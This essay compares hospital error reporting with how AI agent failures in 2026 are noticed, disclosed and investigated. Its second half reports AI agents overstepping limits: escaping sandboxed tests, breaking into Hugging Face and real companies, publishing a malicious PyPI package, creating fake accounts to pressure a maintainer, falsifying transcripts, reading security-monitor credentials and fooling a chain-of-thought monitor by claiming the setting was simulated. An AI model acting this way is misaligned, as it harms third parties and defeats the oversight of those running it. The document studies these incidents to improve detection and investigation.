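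Edmondson's explanation was that staff in these units were more willing to reveal errors. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the questionnaire results, observed each unit and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, apart from one unit. Harvard Magazine quotes a nurse from one of the punitive units as saying, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." In the more open units, managers often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes.

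Comparing errors by how investigators learned of them partly tests this explanation. For errors known only from voluntary reports, the correlation with the manager's coaching was 0.79. For errors that chart review had also found, it was 0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance. If good units had made more mistakes, the correlation should have been strong in the chart review too. With only eight units, though, the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance, and Edmondson accepted that she could not separate how many errors people made from how many were detected.

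Her study is weaker evidence about punishment specifically. The questionnaire asked whether mistakes in the unit were held against people, which is close to asking directly about blame. The correlation was in the expected direction, at 0.44, but was not statistically significant. A good manager may get more reports because staff feel safe, or because she explains what to report and acts on the reports she receives.

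### How much of the gap is fear

The 2012 federal study asked hospital administrators why staff had not reported each missing event. The administrators thought staff would not have seen 62% of all the events as reportable. Staff should have recognised the other 38%, but they reported only 14% of all events, a little over a third of those they should have recognised. Even if staff had reported every event they recognised, more than six in ten would still have been missing.

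Administrators said events often went unreported because nobody had made a visible mistake, the harm was a known side effect, or the harm was slight. They also said some kinds of harm were so common that staff had stopped thinking of them as incidents. Staff reported every fall in the sample, since hospitals train them to, but only one of 17 events involving catheters. When staff didn't report something they normally would, administrators suspected that the staff had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would report it.

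Hospitals gave similar answers in the later study. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, and in under a fifth of cases the hospital did not normally record that kind of event. In another 20%, staff had found it hard to distinguish the harm from the patient's illness, according to Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026).

The 2012 study does not list fear among the reasons for underreporting, but that is weak evidence that fear played no part. The administrators were mostly risk managers and safety officers guessing at other people's motives, and a frightened nurse would be unlikely to confide in them. Someone worried about blame can also sincerely decide that a complication was to be expected.

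The sample also makes any effect of fear look smaller. The inspector general's reviewers judged that better care could have prevented only 43% of the harm in October 2018, and in many of the other cases nobody had done anything to be afraid of. Fear should matter more for the errors that case reviews are meant to examine, especially those known only to the person who made them. Derickson, Fishman and Osatuke (2015), in *Psychological safety and error reporting within Veterans Health Administration hospitals*, found that a substantial minority of employees said they would not report an error.

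Another explanation is that reporting seems pointless. Mark Graban, who writes Lean Blog, uses the researcher Ethan Burris's distinction between fear and futility, and thinks futility mostly explains the 2025 findings. He has heard health workers say they aren't afraid to speak up but it isn't worth the effort. The hospitals' answers don't quite show this, because they are mainly about what counts as harm. Still, staff had reason to be discouraged. Of the 48 captured events for which the inspector general had enough information, hospitals had investigated 17, and 11 of those investigations led to changes.

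Fear of blame keeps some people from reporting some errors, but it can't explain most of the harm that goes unreported. A hospital that promised never to punish anyone would still not hear about catheter infections unless it told staff that it wanted to know about them. Since 2012, the inspector general has been urging federal agencies to define more clearly what should be reported.

### Whether protection brings in more reports

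The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics report incidents, is the usual example of protection that works. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* traces it to the crash of TWA Flight 514 in December 1974. A United Airlines incident two months earlier had foreshadowed the crash, but United had shared the information only within the company.

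The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975. In April 1976 it handed the job of collecting reports to NASA, which cannot punish pilots. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA's explanation that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the system.

The protection has exact limits. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

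- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in an enforcement action during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they learned of it or should have.

NASA's analysts remove anything that could identify the reporter. They return the part of the form with the reporter's name on it as proof of the report, and eventually destroy the original.

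The aviation offer removes a threat and also gives pilots a reason to report. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude, and suspects that a controller saw it, is better off reporting than staying silent. Most just-culture policies in hospitals promise only that a report won't make things worse, which leaves a busy nurse with little personal reason to write one. The aviation offer is presumably most attractive when the FAA might find out anyway, and less so for a mistake that nobody else saw.

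The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, by which time the total had passed two million. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, estimates that the system might receive about 126,000 aviation reports a year. A confidential system can therefore attract many reports and keep attracting them for half a century. But the share of incidents that people report is unknown, because nobody has a count of the incidents. The number of reports also depends on how much people fly. The annual total fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

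It's also hard to tell which feature leads people to report. Immunity, confidentiality and an independent recipient have been combined almost from the start, and electronic forms later made reporting much easier. NASA says that removing the protections would cause a significant loss of safety data, which is plausible but untested. It expects about 85% of its aviation reports to come through airlines, whose employees file them with the company's own programme first. NASA's independence from the regulator can't fully explain why these employees report, since they were already willing to tell their employer.

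Denmark put a similar protection for health workers into law. Its Patient Safety Act, in force since 2004, requires health professionals to report adverse events to a confidential national system. Employers, health authorities and courts may not discipline or punish anyone for making a report. The protection doesn't extend to the conduct reported, so a patient can still complain and the authorities can act on what they learn from the complaint.

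The Danish law introduced a duty to report and protection for those who reported at the same time, so a rise in reports could not show which had worked. Denmark later extended the system to care outside hospitals and allowed patients and relatives to report, which would increase the count even if hospital doctors were no more willing to report than before.

The experience of both countries suggests that protection is compatible with a lot of reporting, and that people who have something to lose probably need it. How much protection adds by itself is unknown. A hospital could test this by introducing protection on some wards before others and comparing the reports with a review of records, which would at least distinguish a change in candour from a change in harm.

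### Too many reports, too few investigations

In *The problem with incident reporting*, Macrae (2015) argues that the effort to get more reports is partly misdirected: "We collect too much and do too little." In his view, health care copied aviation's reporting systems without the investigations that made them work. Airlines had investigated serious incidents for decades before they built reporting systems. They used a report to start an inquiry, so it didn't need to be detailed or even accurate. Hospitals had no comparable tradition of investigation. They built databases and classification schemes, then measured their success by how many reports they collected.

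Macrae's clearest example is patient falls, which made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in the English health service's national system. People seldom learn much from another report of an ordinary fall, and Macrae would count common falls in some other way. He also notes that repeated reports of the same event may mean that a hospital's staff report well but nobody learns. Airline safety investigators, by contrast, worry about getting so many reports that they miss the important ones.

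Macrae would have hospitals ask staff to report specific problems, such as missing critical equipment, while keeping a category for anything unexpected. Reports would go to a safety team outside the normal management chain, because a line manager may filter bad news or use it to punish someone. Staff would also take part in the investigation. Many hospital reporting systems give them very little feedback, and he thinks even good feedback leaves them too passive.

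NASA's system has some of what he asks for. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and they can telephone the reporter before the name is removed from the form. When a report reveals a hazard, they alert whoever can fix it, though NASA can't order anyone to act. After one such alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots might miss in bad weather. But NASA also collects reports on a large scale. It has issued about one alert for every 280 reports, though it also uses reports for research and a monthly newsletter. Processing them costs about $3 million a year.

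Macrae's call for hospitals to be more selective about reporting is more compatible than it seems with the inspector general's call for them to capture more harm. Hospitals can estimate the amount of harm by reviewing a sample of records, without requiring a nurse to fill in a form for every infection. Staff would then be free to report what the records are unlikely to contain, such as a near miss or a piece of equipment that everyone has learned to work around.

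Selectivity is risky, however, because it depends on staff reporting the serious cases, and in the 2012 study they reported two out of 18. Hospitals in that study investigated 28 of the 40 events that staff reported, but changed a policy after only five.

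## How agent failures come to light, or do not

Hospital staff leave much harm unreported because they don't regard it as something to report. The problem is worse for people who run AI agents, because nobody has settled what counts as an agent failure.

### What counts as a case

Agent failures lack the natural boundary that a patient usually gives a hospital case. Anthropic counts four runs of one test as a single incident because all four attacked the same company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's tests used an improvised message board in July 2026, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. That also counts as one incident. Three reported incidents may therefore involve three runs or several hundred.

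People also disagree about which events qualify. Ezell and colleagues reserve "incident" for events that cause harm. METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, collects events in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, harmful or not. On May 8, 2026, an OpenAI agent whose task depended on files it couldn't reach tried to get onto the internet through Artifactory, a shared store of software packages. The attempt failed, so it caused no harm. Clinicians would call it a near miss, and it was an early sign of what agents did to Hugging Face two months later.

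Following the hospital terms, an agent case can be defined as an incident in which an agent's own actions caused or could have caused harm, together with every run involved. This excludes attacks that only target an AI system and harm from a person acting on a chatbot's bad advice. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) separates these two categories from events in which the agent acted.

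Someone still has to set a threshold for "could have" and decide which events deserve a review. In its own tests, METR classed more than 100 solutions as cheating, far too many to review one by one. OpenAI adds that users sometimes want an agent to take an unexpected shortcut.

### What an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent failures into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. The system factors include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the scaffolding (the code that passes information between the model and its tools).

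A log of the agent's actions is often not enough to tell a system factor from a cognitive error. Suppose a coding agent leaves a bug in place because the scaffolding passed on only some of the error messages. The agent looks careless in the log, and an investigator would have to inspect the scaffolding to learn that the agent never received the rest.

Other causes are harder to identify from the log. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and found that it had become excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI thought that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. Nobody outside the company could have worked that out by reading the model's conversations.

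Investigators need the agent's activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and details of the tools the agent used. Ezell and colleagues want developers to include some of this material in incident reports and keep the rest available to investigators who request it. Some causes will still fit two categories. For example, a badly chosen reward, the score that a model learns to raise during training, is part of the system but also defines the task. Ezell and colleagues would put it in whichever category points most clearly to a remedy.

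The logs themselves may also be wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the transcript to make it look as if they had run a different command. The falsifications were small. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed altered the logs its monitors read.

### What the collections contain

Kumar and colleagues gathered 602 candidate events from sources such as incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to 2026, each with a supporting source and a quotation from it. An agent built on generative AI acted in 336 of these, and 81 of the 336 (24%) involved harm to a real party. The table covers all 487 records.

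| How the event surfaced | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker involved | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw that someone reported to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Researchers who report a flaw to a vendor have usually shown that it could cause harm before it has. The share of records that involve real harm, 24%, therefore depends heavily on how many such researchers publish. One website, Embrace the Red, was the first source for 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved real harm. Without that website the share is 31%, and without the ten largest sources it is 40%.

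The registry can't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many ran without incident. It also can't show that more autonomous agents are more dangerous. Real harm occurred in 54% of the records on fully autonomous systems, compared with 8% for assistants, but the two groups came to light in different ways. The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. InjecAgent tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in what they read, and all 1,054 of its cases involve an attacker. The PocketOS deletion and 92 of the registry's records involved no attacker.

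METR assembled a smaller collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. The collection lists 44 events and scores each for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task. METR chose the 18 events it found most interesting from its own tests and took another 24 from public documents. Companies supplied only two, on condition of anonymity, which is roughly how pilots' reports reach NASA.

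Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's published reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. None came from Google or Meta, although both took part in METR's assessment. A company that publishes more will account for more of the cases in any collection built from publications, so these counts are not evidence that Anthropic's agents behaved worst. Similarly, the best-led hospital units in Edmondson's study had the most recorded errors.

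No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. That is true of the cases it has, but an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the collection, so the absence of such cases is weak evidence that they are rare. METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

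### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

A collection of cases can include only failures that someone has noticed, and until late July 2026 Anthropic had not noticed several of its own. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching its cybersecurity tests for anything similar, and it halted all such tests that day after finding transcripts in which its Claude models might have reached the internet.

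*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that by July 24 Anthropic had found three incidents among 141,006 runs. In six runs, Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations because tests that should have been sealed off were mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic notified the organisations on July 27. The two it reached had not noticed anything. The earliest incident dated from April, and the evidence had been in the transcripts since then. Anthropic acknowledges that it and the outside firm that built the tests could have reviewed those records more thoroughly.

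To save time, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which was the oldest of the four.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

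The scan found the four again, which is some reassurance that the method works, but Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the scan. The first stage could also miss failures that did not involve the internet, such as an agent deleting files on an internal machine. A developer can also search only the records it holds. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a further incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic has not yet assessed that incident in the same way.

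### Eight weeks of signals at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff, by contrast, saw parts of the problem while it was happening. Agents had started leaving notes for one another in Artifactory in May, and the notes grew into a message board. The table follows the chronology in OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. | The report gives no response. |
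| June 27 | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test and found that they were using a message board. | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop. |
| July 4–7 | Artifactory went down under heavy agent traffic. Responders found signs that someone had taken administrator control of it. | They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version. Hacking tests resumed on July 7. |
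| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in. | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. |
| July 19 | The security tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. | Responders investigated and stopped the test that was running. |
| July 20 | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. | They called Hugging Face, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same event. |

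The agents were back on the internet by July 8 and compromised Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI linked it to the agents.

Information was lost inside the company. The responders on June 27 knew that agents were using a message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents on July 5 and 6 were aware of neither its existence nor its significance. They handled the outage much as they would have handled any compromised server. They sensibly closed the weaknesses and told the software's maker about the flaw, but they restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing.

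Stopping that one test on June 27 might not have helped, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that OpenAI launched on or after July 7. To prevent the attack, OpenAI would have had to keep its hacking tests halted until someone had explained the message board. An effective response in late May might have achieved more. The research model behind most of the attack was in training while agents had the message board and unintended internet access, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded this sort of behaviour.

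### Where the reports were lost

In medicine, the share of events that get reported equals the share that people notice multiplied by the share of noticed events that they report. Separating these two shares helps show whether people at a given company are missing agent failures or noticing them without reporting them.

Anthropic had noticed none of its incidents until July 23, so nobody's willingness to report made any difference. The first search found three of the four incidents now known. The true share noticed is still unknown, because more than four may have occurred. The incidents were spread over several months, but a chart of Anthropic's disclosures by date would show a sudden outbreak in the summer of 2026, because the first search took place in July.

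At OpenAI, people saw the message board at least twice before the attack, but they may not have recognised it as an incident. A responder who finds agents probing a network during a hacking test could think the probing is part of the test, much as hospital staff think of catheter infections as part of normal care. If that happened with the June alert, the failure was one of recognition, as it is for most unreported harm in hospitals. If the responder did recognise an incident and it went no further, the failure came at the next step, reporting, where fear would matter more.

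Automated monitoring can catch a larger share of failures without relying on people to report them. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents* describes a system that reviews tens of millions of runs by the company's internal coding agents. The system identified every incident that employees had reported, and others that they had not. The hospital studies that compared staff reports with patients' records had a similar result. But OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on coding work and paid less attention to the research runs where the trouble developed.

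OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, though a failure is easier to catch when you already know what it looked like. Anthropic ran a similar check on its first three incidents with several kinds of monitor. One, which reads the model's chain of thought, missed the most serious incident because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. Agents could also interfere with detection directly. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the secrets OpenAI's agents read in the company's internal systems included credentials for its security monitoring tool.

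### Whether fear explains the delay

OpenAI mostly cites confusion as the reason, saying that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Its planned changes include rules on which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who may stop a test. The need to write these rules in August suggests that the company did not have clear answers to those questions in June.

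This account also fits a second episode, in which OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. The company handled this as misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, but handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the wiki incident did not fit cleanly into either of the relevant categories in the European code of practice. OpenAI said at the time that neither it nor the field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment.

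But OpenAI has a reason to prefer this explanation, because people forgive failing to recognise something new more readily than choosing to ignore a warning. There is some evidence that OpenAI ignored warnings. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times story about two employees who emailed top executives, worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. According to the story, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said no extra security followed.

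If the story is right, those two employees were not too frightened to speak, and a promise not to punish honest error would have changed nothing. Their experience is closer to the futility that Lean Blog describes among health workers. It also suggests that an on-call engineer may worry less about blame for a mistake than about being the person who held up a release, and just culture doesn't address that second worry. Nothing published shows that this worry affected the decision on June 27.

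Fear of blame more naturally explains what companies disclose to outsiders. Reuters reported, according to The Next Web, that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. A spokesperson said the legal team had not discouraged an investigation. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack much faster, announcing it the day after making the connection, but it was under much more pressure to do so than it was with the dormant wiki. Hugging Face had already gone public, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent for long.

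These are only two episodes, and the evidence that would settle the question is unpublished. OpenAI has not said whom the team told in late May, why on-call staff let the June test continue, or whether anyone objected. Wijk and colleagues could not answer these questions because their investigation excluded both OpenAI's own inquiry and the earlier incidents in training. The investigators of the fluorouracil overdose in Alberta interviewed the staff involved. Nobody has published anything comparable about OpenAI's responders, so outsiders can't tell whether they saw no problem or saw one and thought it unwise to say so.

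The public record of the incidents is also incomplete. On September 16 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that it was also introducing a process for employees to raise safety issues internally. Two months later California sued the company. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem. Even if the figure is accurate, it is hard to compare with the six reports, because it could count separate events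 or many runs within a handful of events.

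## Establishing why an agent acted as it did

Anthropic searched its own transcripts and found four incidents. It then explained them twice, about six weeks apart, and the second explanation contradicted part of the first.

### The four incidents

All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. An outside firm, Irregular, built all the exercises. Anthropic reports that each model was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. The models weren't told which systems they were allowed to attack. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

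Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It found a route to the internet, then read that someone at the fictional target regularly installed a Python package that did not exist on PyPI, the public site where most Python users get their software. It published a malicious package under that name, which took well over a thousand actions, mostly because PyPI required an email address and many email providers required a phone number. At one point the model looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, probably all belonging to security firms that scan new software. One machine leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that firm's live database.

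Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions trying to get the flag from its assigned target, a fictional company, and failed. It then found a real company with almost the same name and attacked that instead. In the most aggressive of its four runs, the model downloaded user records and deleted an account.

An unreleased research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model reached the internet, tested at length whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was a sealed replica. The model mistook neighbouring machines for other competitors' targets and broke into one. Later it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

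An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target by giving it a network address that another machine was using. It tried to abort the exercise, but the command didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times, and eventually took administrator control of a third party's machine and read one person's private information. Anthropic has studied this incident in less depth than the others.

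### Two diagnoses

In July 2026, before it knew of the Opus 4.6 incident, Anthropic called the other three "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that surrounds a model during a test. In Anthropic's account, the models had been misinformed, wrote that the systems they found were simulated, and did what the exercise asked. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without prompting.

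Some facts in the July report already fitted this account badly. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 had written early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then convinced itself that it was not on the real internet, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. Anthropic conceded that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever the model believed.

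In September Anthropic concluded that the models had shown two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, which means reading evidence selectively to justify what one is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when that could cause harm. The company said it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based only on what Claude had said. It said it had made those claims because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

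The revised explanation still included the misconfiguration, because a sealed network would have prevented all four incidents. It differed in its account of how the models behaved once the network was open.

### Reading the reasoning and asking questions

Anthropic first examined the models' chain of thought. This explained much of Opus 4.7's behavior, because the model wrote plainly that it had found a real website with real users. Mythos 5's reasoning was harder to use. The model treated the results of 72% of its actions as part of a simulation and did not address whether they were simulated in another 27%. It clearly labeled a result as a sign of the real internet only three times.

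Researchers then showed each result, by itself, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results to be likely products of real systems. So the model could recognise the evidence, but something about the long run led it to read the same evidence differently. Part of that difference may be reasonable, because the copies saw each result without its context, which included Anthropic's assurance that there was no internet. That assurance gave the model in the long run some reason to take a realistic web page for a good imitation. This comparison alone can't distinguish bias from a fair inference from a false premise.

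A second method is to stop the transcript at some point, insert a question and sample the model's answer, which may reveal what the chain of thought leaves out. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at many points whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after the model committed to publishing the package, about 88% of answers acknowledged that they might. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package. It later rose to about 40% after the software condensed the model's history into a summary, which is routine in long tasks because a model can only handle a limited amount of text.

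Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when researchers presented the question as a private note that operators wouldn't see. In some cases, researchers asked why it was going ahead after it had admitted a small chance of real harm, such as 10%. In 56% of those cases, it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. In 7%, it stopped or scaled back its actions.

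Anthropic reasons that when two answers contradict each other, at least one can't be an honest report of what the model believes. That assumes the model has a settled belief. The model might instead have none and produce whichever answer fits the question.

Leading questions make an agent's account of its actions less reliable. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of its answers that it was authorised to enter the company's system. When researchers asked who had given that permission, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not. The research model likewise admitted at least some bias every time researchers accused it of bias. The questions may have helped the models notice something they had overlooked, or the models may simply have agreed with the questioner. The same doubt applies to the confession Jer Crane got from the agent that deleted his database.

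### Changing the evidence

Resampling doesn't rely on the model's account of itself, because researchers change the evidence and watch what the model does.

Anthropic did this at action 67 of the Mythos 5 transcript, where the model was about to commit to the PyPI plan. When researchers added clearer signs of a real network, the share of copies that wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share that went on to act outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. This is the best evidence against the July diagnosis, because if the model had acted as it did because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it act outside the exercise less often.

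When researchers added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, no copy published the package by the original route, although 22% looked for a simulated way to publish it. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped 90% of copies when it was the last thing in their context, but only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's own recent activity outweighs an instruction it has just received.

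Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. With the transcript unchanged, 69% of copies engaged with the real company's system. Adding a record that showed a business registered years earlier made almost no difference, at 67%, because Opus 4.7 already treated the company as real. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and nearly all of those copies only read from the system without changing anything. A firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 had assumed that it had permission. Two incidents that looked alike in July therefore had different causes, and a remedy for one might not have prevented the other.

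The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so a misconfigured connection can't explain what they did.

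In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the model from a point just before it submitted the code and edited the summary of earlier work it resumed from. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. Once they had added about four, most copies they questioned directly said that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, every copy they left to continue the task kept attacking. When they also added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, three of 25 copies still attacked.

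These results look harsher than Anthropic's, where one blunt line completely closed off the original route. The position of the evidence may explain some of the difference. Anthropic put its line in the newest result, while the British researchers put theirs in a summary of past work, and Anthropic's test with reminders suggests that older text has less effect.

Both teams found that Mythos 5 gave better answers than its conduct would suggest. Deception could explain this gap, but Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may instead carry over well to direct questions and poorly to long, difficult tasks, which would produce the same gap without the model hiding anything. Testing their explanation would require detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

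### How one case becomes a rate

The research model's decision to stop shows what resampling can add to a case review. The decision was probably luck, although in July it had looked like good news about the newest model. Anthropic later restarted the model repeatedly from action 1,238, where it had recognised the real company, and let it take up to ten actions each time. The model backed off in 5.5% of these replays.

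What that rate implies for a longer run depends on an assumption. Suppose every further stretch of ten actions brings a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping. The chance that the model is still attacking after *n* stretches is then:

(1 − 0.055)ⁿ

About 51% of runs would still be attacking after 12 stretches (120 actions) and about 10% after 40 stretches (400 actions), so nearly all would stop eventually. If instead a few runs are disposed to stop at once and the others never are, about 94% would still be attacking after 120 actions, and the same share after 400. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth, but longer replays would help to settle it.

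The researchers also changed what the model had in front of it, including the opening words of its reasoning:

| Change to the transcript | Replays in which the model backed off |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company details made to look fictitious | 0% |
| Reasoning begins by stating that the setting is simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning begins with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning begins by stating that the setting is real | 100% |

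The real name mattered, since the model never stopped without it, but the name was seldom enough unless the researchers also wrote the right conclusion into the model's reasoning. The neutral statement raised the rate to 14%, which suggests that interfering with the reasoning may have some effect whatever the words are, though far less than the right conclusion, which raised the rate to 100%.

Another change points to a cause outside the model. When researchers told the model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible, it always gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The original exercise offered no such exit, and the exit that Opus 4.6 tried to use was broken.

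No hospital review can produce rates like these. The closest the Alberta investigators came was to hold five test sessions with nurses who had not been present at the event.

However, the replays don't put the model back in exactly the same position. In longer replays, a Claude model simulates the internet, and it may do so unconvincingly. Each copy also inherits a history of harmful actions that it may simply continue. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it showed too much awareness of being in a simulation for them to trust the results. If later models show the same awareness, the method will become less useful.

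The rates also depend heavily on the set-up. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of AISI's original runs. In Anthropic's simulated version of such exercises, it did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, but an automated auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour. Neither figure measures how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. Anthropic trusts differences between conditions, such as 5.5% versus 100%, more than any single rate.

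### Inside the model and back through its training

Interpretability tools examine a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. Anthropic used two of these tools. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into a written description. The other tool measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word, such as "perhaps".

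Both gave hints that Mythos 5 expressed more confidence in its reasoning than its internal state supported. Signals for words of doubt appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched set. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation, the written descriptions indicated that the environment was real. This second result would be more informative with a count of how often the tool also indicates a real environment during a genuine simulation.

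The descriptions can also be wrong or merely restate the text. In 4% of the answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, the tool described something like building a justification. Anthropic points out that an answer arguing that the environment is simulated is plainly a justification, whether or not the model is sincere. The company considers these results inconclusive by themselves, which seems right.

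Anthropic also looked for the origin of the behaviour in records of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and whatever scores well is reinforced. It found mild forms of biased reasoning in 2% to 3% of Mythos 5's practice runs. The most common was breaking an instruction on the grounds that the tests wouldn't check. In about 0.025% of runs, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that the setting was simulated. The setting was in fact simulated in those runs, and some of the tasks were faulty and had no proper solution. If training had consistently rewarded either habit, one would expect it to have become more common over the course of training, but neither did.

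The search found no single root cause, but it did find a decision that probably contributed. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only the first with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task can't be done. Some weak evidence suggested that these exercises made the model lazy. Employees found the second version much more usable, and it scored only slightly worse on alignment tests, so Anthropic released that one. Anthropic now says that leaving out the exercises was a mistake.

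A later experiment supports this. Researchers took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it on more of these exercises. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The test used simulated scenarios, and the two original versions also differed in how training penalised unnecessary questions. The experiment is good evidence for a contributing factor, but it does not explain why Mythos 5 was so much worse than other models.

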